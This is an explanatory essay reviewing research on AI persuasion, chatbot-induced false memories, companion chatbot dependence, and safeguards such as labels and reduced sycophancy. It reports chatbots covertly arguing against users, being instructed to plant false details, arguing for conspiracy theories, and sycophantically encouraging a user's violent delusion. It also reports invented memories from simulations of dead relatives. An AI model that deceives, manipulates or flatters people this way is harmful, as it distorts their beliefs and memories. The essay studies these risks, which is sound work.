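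When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's advantage to the amount of information it provided. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up.

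The persuasion research comes closest to Chan's here. A person who can't spot a false claim during a conversation might later remember it as something they learned elsewhere. The follow-up survey measured opinions and donations, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

People in that experiment knew they were discussing a political question. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the hidden influence that worries Chan and her co-authors. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the person's view without disclosing it was doing so. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

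Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation.

The same reasoning applies to *Slip Through the Chat*. The researchers arranged for participants to have a whole conversation about the article. In ordinary use, a chatbot could distort someone's memory of a news story only if that person brought the story up or agreed to discuss it. However, the eight-week trial tested covert argument about one policy, not false memories, so a chatbot that planted a false detail about a candidate might be more or less effective.

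Some experiments bear more directly on voting. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe a study in *Nature* in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive. These results make it more plausible that AI could affect an election, but by persuading voters, which doesn't require changing their memory of an event.

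Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, belief in it rose substantially, but a later correction reversed the effect. Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that false memories resist correction. If that is true of the ones AI creates, a false memory could outlast a false belief, but they acknowledge that their experiment did not examine this.

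These effects are harder to find outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that the best models now out-persuade the best humans in studies but argues that there is no evidence of this outside them. He reasons that campaigns and intelligence agencies already have the technology, so if it worked as well in practice, people should be seeing the results. This is a fair challenge to claims of mass persuasion but a weaker one to claims about false memories, because people don't notice their own and nobody is likely to discover them without a record of what each person originally saw.

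### How others use the memory studies

In August 2024, The Atlantic cited the group's work on memory in an article warning that chatbots and AI search engines spread misinformation less obviously than a fake article or video does. The article was about mistakes chatbots make in everyday use, but the chatbots in the witness study and *Slip Through the Chat* were instructed by the researchers to mislead people. Neither experiment could therefore show how often an ordinary chatbot's mistakes lead to false memories.

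The scientists themselves can also leave out limits when they summarise the work. In their review, Loftus and colleagues write that AI chatbots produced more false memories than a "more conventional" way of interviewing witnesses. The comparison was with an online form, though readers of the review, which appeared in a journal of legal and criminological psychology, may well picture a police officer. The difference was also no longer significant a week later.

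They then discuss how people who post AI-altered material online could shape what many others believe about elections and pandemics. They are more careful here, describing false beliefs about the world as "another kind of misinformation", separate from false memories of one's own past. The evidence they cite for this influence comes from research on how misinformation spreads, including a study of the COVID-19 pandemic, not from the AI memory experiments.

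## Companion chatbots and the proposed safeguards

People in the three memory experiments encountered the misleading questions, chats or pictures in a single session, but someone who turns to a chatbot for company may talk to it every day, often about their own life. The chatbot-use trial Chan co-authored measured loneliness and dependence, so it provides only indirect evidence about memory.

### The four-week trial

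Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups and asked them to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some typed, some spoke to a version with a neutral, professional voice, and the rest spoke to a version with a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice. Within each mode, some people chose their own topics, some got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and the rest got a non-personal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

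People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the study and socialised less. They also scored higher on emotional dependence, meaning distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, and on problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use. The coefficients below show how strongly daily use was associated with each outcome, after adjusting for people's earlier scores.

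| Outcome | Scale | Coefficient for daily use | Difference for five extra minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 0.03 | 0.15 higher |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | −0.05 | 0.25 lower |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 higher |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.20 higher |

The last column is based on the assumption that each coefficient is the difference associated with one extra minute of use a day, since the researchers chart their results against minutes of use. If they rescaled the minutes first, the links are probably weaker than the column shows. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, so five extra minutes would roughly double it. If the assumption is right, the difference in loneliness is small and the difference in dependence is larger, but most people started near the bottom of the dependence scale, with an average of 1.45 after the first week.

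How lonely people were at the start mattered far more than how long they used the chatbot each day. Someone who started the month one point lonelier than another person tended to finish it 0.88 of a point lonelier. By the same per-minute estimate, two people's daily use would have to differ by about 29 minutes to produce that gap, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day.

The trial can't show that heavy use made anyone lonelier, because the researchers assigned the voices and topics but participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result, and adjusting for loneliness on the first day would not account for that. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants were slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable at the end of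 the month than at the start, which Fang and colleagues acknowledge could be due to holidays or the time of year.

The comparisons between voices and topics are based on random assignment, but the differences are tiny. The largest advantage of either voice over typing was in emotional dependence, where people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 lower on the five-point scale. Even that comparison does not rest on random assignment alone, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the voices had increased. The advantages also faded among heavier users.

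People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, non-personal conversation was associated with more dependence. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot more for decisions and problem-solving than for emotional support. If so, people who don't think of it as a friend may be the most exposed to its factual mistakes.

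About 70% of the participants had never used a companion chatbot such as Replika, and most spent only a few minutes a day on the task. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who use companion chatbots for hours a day.

### From company to memory

Fang and colleagues did not test whether anyone's memories or beliefs became less accurate. The argument that companionship with a chatbot could distort memory depends on trust, repetition and agreement, and the evidence for each comes from a different source.

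In the trial, people who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, but the researchers measured trust only at the end, so either could have come first. In the witness study, Chan and colleagues suggest that personalised replies may add to a chatbot's influence over memory. A chatbot that someone talks to every day also has many chances to repeat a suggestion. If a user shared an uncertain memory, a sycophantic reply would work like the confirmatory feedback in the robbery experiment. Companion chatbots could plausibly create false memories this way, but neither study tested whether they do.

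There is better evidence that people forget what came from an AI. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants developed ideas with or without AI and later had to identify where each idea came from. They were right 92.4% of the time when they worked without AI throughout, and 79.3% when they used it throughout. When AI supplied the idea and they developed it alone, they were right only 37.7% of the time. A person who accepts a chatbot's suggestion about their past and then dwells on it alone is in a similar position, though the experiment did not test people's memories of their own lives.

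Two philosophers have recently described how chatbots might distort memory over time. One of them, Osler (2025), argues in *Hallucinating with AI* that false memories and beliefs can develop in the exchange between a person and a chatbot, so that people hallucinate with AI instead of just receiving its errors. The final version of the paper appeared in *Philosophy & Technology* in February 2026, according to Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*.

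Osler starts from distributed cognition, the view that thinking and remembering can take place partly in the tools people use. In the standard example, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's, keeps addresses in a notebook and relies on it as other people rely on memory. Osler replaces the notebook with a chatbot. Otto asks it for his favourite places in New York, and it lists a museum that doesn't exist among the real ones. If it then generates a picture of him there, he may come to remember visiting it.

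In Osler's other main example, the error starts with the user. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told his Replika companion, "Sarai", that he was an assassin who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot was encouraging, and on Christmas Day he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Doctors later judged that he was suffering from psychosis. Osler argues that a chatbot can seem both an authoritative source and a companion, so its agreement makes a private belief feel shared. Osler says it is speculative to suggest that Sarai's approval also helped turn Chail's belief into action.

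Osler's 2025 preprint cites none of Chan's studies. It uses reported cases and thought experiments to explain how companions might distort memory, but does not measure whether they do. Some modelling supports the idea of mutual reinforcement. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of work on AI-associated delusions, describes a simulation by Dohnány and colleagues in which a chatbot's sycophancy and a user's paranoia increased each other. The simulation had no human participants and modelled belief, not memory.

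Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a narrower argument about chatbots that imitate the dead. *Philosophy & Technology* published her paper, "Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion", in November 2026, and SmarterArticles describes it in *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026). Ward uses "mnemonic distortion" to mean that a chatbot's inventions about a dead person become part of how the user remembers them. Replies based on real messages and replies the model has made up come in the same familiar voice, and the accurate ones make the made-up ones more believable. Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well that contains unmarked invented passages.

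Ward accepts that memory is already unreliable and that a sibling's stories can also change how someone remembers a parent, but argues that a chatbot adds a particular risk, which depends on its design. Ward considers a photograph safer because it adds no new claims about the person. That holds for an unedited photograph, but Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that people on TikTok already use AI to animate pictures of dead relatives.

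For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had spent at least a month talking to simulations of people who had died. According to SmarterArticles, one woman showed a photograph to a chatbot playing her grandmother. It replied that the day had been windy, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck. The woman could not remember this, and asked the interviewers whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had made it up.

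Nobody could tell her whether the scarf was real, so it can't be counted as a false memory. She also still knew that the story had come from the chatbot. The worry is that in a few years she might remember the scarf but forget where the story came from.

### Warnings, reflection and less agreement

Pataranutaporn and colleagues propose public awareness campaigns and changes to the design of AI tools. The easiest design change is to add a warning. The closest experiment on chatbots, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), tested labels on a chatbot that gave sycophantic advice. None of the labels made people less susceptible to the advice, although the more detailed ones, which explained how such a chatbot behaves and what effect it has, changed how people saw the chatbot.

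The researchers suggest that a warning affects what people think of the AI when they stop to consider it, while sycophancy may work by making them feel understood. They also suggest that generic warnings don't feel personally relevant, and that a warning may make people rely on the system more by leaving them thinking they understand it. The experiment was about advice, and a warning about a specific false detail might work better than a general one about flattery. But the experiment gives designers little reason to expect much from small print saying that the chatbot can make mistakes.

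Scepticism does not seem to be enough either. In *First Impressions* (2026), people made decisions using AI summaries alongside user reviews. They said they preferred the reviews, but summaries they had marked as unhelpful often still influenced them. The AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked it that way. The researchers doubt that more scepticism would help in such cases, because people were already sceptical and had not noticed the influence.

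They suggest prompting users to reflect on how the AI has affected their decision. For memory, the equivalent might be asking people to write down what they remember before they see a summary or talk to a chatbot, so that they have a record to compare with later. Dando and Adam's experiment with the neutral police chatbot gives some support for this. People who gave an early account remembered more a week later, although no participants encountered misinformation in between.

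Designers could also make the chatbot agree less. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested systems that store information from past conversations for a chatbot to use later. When the chatbot had challenged a user's mistake in the stored conversation, it was less sycophantic afterwards. With a system called Zep, the rate of sycophancy fell from 24.8% to 15.7% on moral questions and from 8.5% to 3.6% on science questions. The rate fell sharply in every system when the user had also admitted the mistake. These figures do not show whether users would remember more accurately, but this approach does not depend on people noticing a warning.

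Such a safeguard works best when the chatbot has access to the facts. Osler doubts that fact-checking and reduced sycophancy will solve the problem, because a chatbot has little to go on besides the user's account when the subject is the user's mother or an argument with a partner. The chatbot could tell the user that it doesn't have the answer. Osler expects companies to be reluctant to discourage these conversations, because the conversations build the attachment that keeps people coming back.

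Fang and colleagues want chatbots that can handle emotional subjects without encouraging dependence or replacing human relationships, and they want AI education to cover the psychological effects of chatbots as well as the technology. They also suggest that companies could look for vulnerable users by behavior such as long daily use or frequent requests for emotional support. A company would have to monitor people's most private conversations to do this, and the trial's warning signs may not identify the right people because they come from separate correlations.

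The researchers' most specific idea is that a chatbot could become more emotionally distant as someone uses it more, and encourage them to spend time with other people. Their own results are a reason for caution, because among heavy users an emotionally distant chatbot was also associated with loneliness and less socialising, and the neutral voice was associated with worse outcomes than the engaging one. A lonely person whose chatbot became distant might call a friend, or might just feel rejected. The researchers call for more work on the right balance, and the obvious next step would be a trial that randomly assigned people to a chatbot that becomes more distant with use.

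### Labels and original pictures

In her interview with New Scientist, Chan proposed giving users control over AI edits and tagging altered photographs. The edited-images experiment used a similar tag, labelling the edited pictures as AI-enhanced, and people who saw those pictures still had more false memories than the control group.

A label therefore doesn't fully protect people from false memories. The experiment can't show how much the label reduced them, if at all, because no group saw the edited pictures without it. Testing this would take only one more group of participants.

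The wording of a label may also matter, since "AI-enhanced" could mean that software sharpened the picture or that it gave the bride a smile. A label such as "expression changed" would show people which part of their memory to protect. If phones edit most pictures automatically, a specific label would also be more useful because people would soon stop noticing a general one that appeared on everything. Social media platforms could detect edited images and label them, but these labels would have the same weakness if detection could show only that AI was involved.

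User control addresses a different problem, which is that people may not know their phone has changed anything. Pataranutaporn and colleagues give the example of a camera app that removes bystanders from a photograph and keeps no original. A phone that asked first, or always saved the unedited version, would give people something to check but wouldn't prompt them to check it. Saved originals are most useful when someone else, such as a journalist or a court, has a reason to look.

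Rules requiring political campaigns to disclose their use of AI would give voters some information about a picture's source and let reporters hold campaigns to account. But the edited-images experiment does not show that voters who read the disclosure would remember the pictured rally accurately. Supporters can also edit and share pictures without the campaign's involvement, and a screenshot can leave out the disclosure.

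In Costello and colleagues' experiment, correcting people after the fact reduced their belief in conspiracy theories. But people might accept that a protest was peaceful and still seem to remember soldiers there. An experiment on correcting false memories would need to ask people both what they believe and what they remember.

### Checks for police and courts

Unlike ordinary users, police and courts can insist on records and pay people to examine them. Training could teach officers and lawyers to recognise a misleading question or an approving reply in a chatbot's transcript.

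Checks are most useful before a witness sees the AI's version. Police could take a first account using neutral questions, then ask which pictures, posts or summaries the witness has already seen. They could obtain the original file of any photograph as well as the copy on the witness's phone. If a chatbot conducts the interview, someone would also have to check its instructions, since the false details in the robbery experiment came from the researchers' briefing.

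A recent study gives a reason to check AI-written reports too. Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno asked two consumer AI systems for neutral, factual summaries of short animated clips in which a car hits a pedestrian. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision. The study also found that when people read a summary with a wrong detail, their memory of the clip shifted towards that detail.

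Nobody had told those systems to mislead anyone, whereas the chatbots in the studies Chan co-wrote had been told to. Leaving out a collision is also a different mistake from inventing a knife, and 20 summaries of nearly identical clips are weak evidence of how often AI makes mistakes in general. Still, an officer would be better protected by writing down what happened before reading an AI-drafted report, then checking the draft against the body-camera recording, than by simply approving it.

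### Changing memories on purpose

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that AI-edited pictures could reduce symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. An edited picture from a difficult period might show sunshine instead of a gloomy sky, or draw attention to a moment of joy. They say the pictures might also improve self-esteem, but that any benefit has to be weighed against the integrity of a person's memories and possible long-term effects.

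Their experiment offers little evidence that this would work as treatment. It changed what people remembered about strangers' photographs after a few minutes and did not measure whether anyone felt better. A traumatic memory may be much harder to alter, and a patient who came to remember a sunnier sky could still be just as distressed by the event.

A therapist would need the patient's informed consent, which means telling them that the picture is false and what it is meant to change. The treatment may still affect a patient who knows this, since people formed false memories from pictures they had been told were AI-enhanced. That finding also weakens the case for labels.

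If the treatment succeeded, even a patient who had consented to it might later forget that anyone had edited the picture. They would then be relying on a false memory without knowing it, and could hardly change their mind about a treatment they no longer remembered. Clinicians could keep the original and a record of the edits, but they would have to decide whether to remind the patient, which might undo the benefit.

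Other people may also depend on the memory. A victim of an assault might want to soften the memory of it and later have to testify, and the treatment would then have altered evidence. Families can face a milder version of this problem. One person Li and Lan interviewed chose to "gradually forget" a dead father's harsher traits. That may have been a comfort, but a brother or sister might have wanted those traits remembered.
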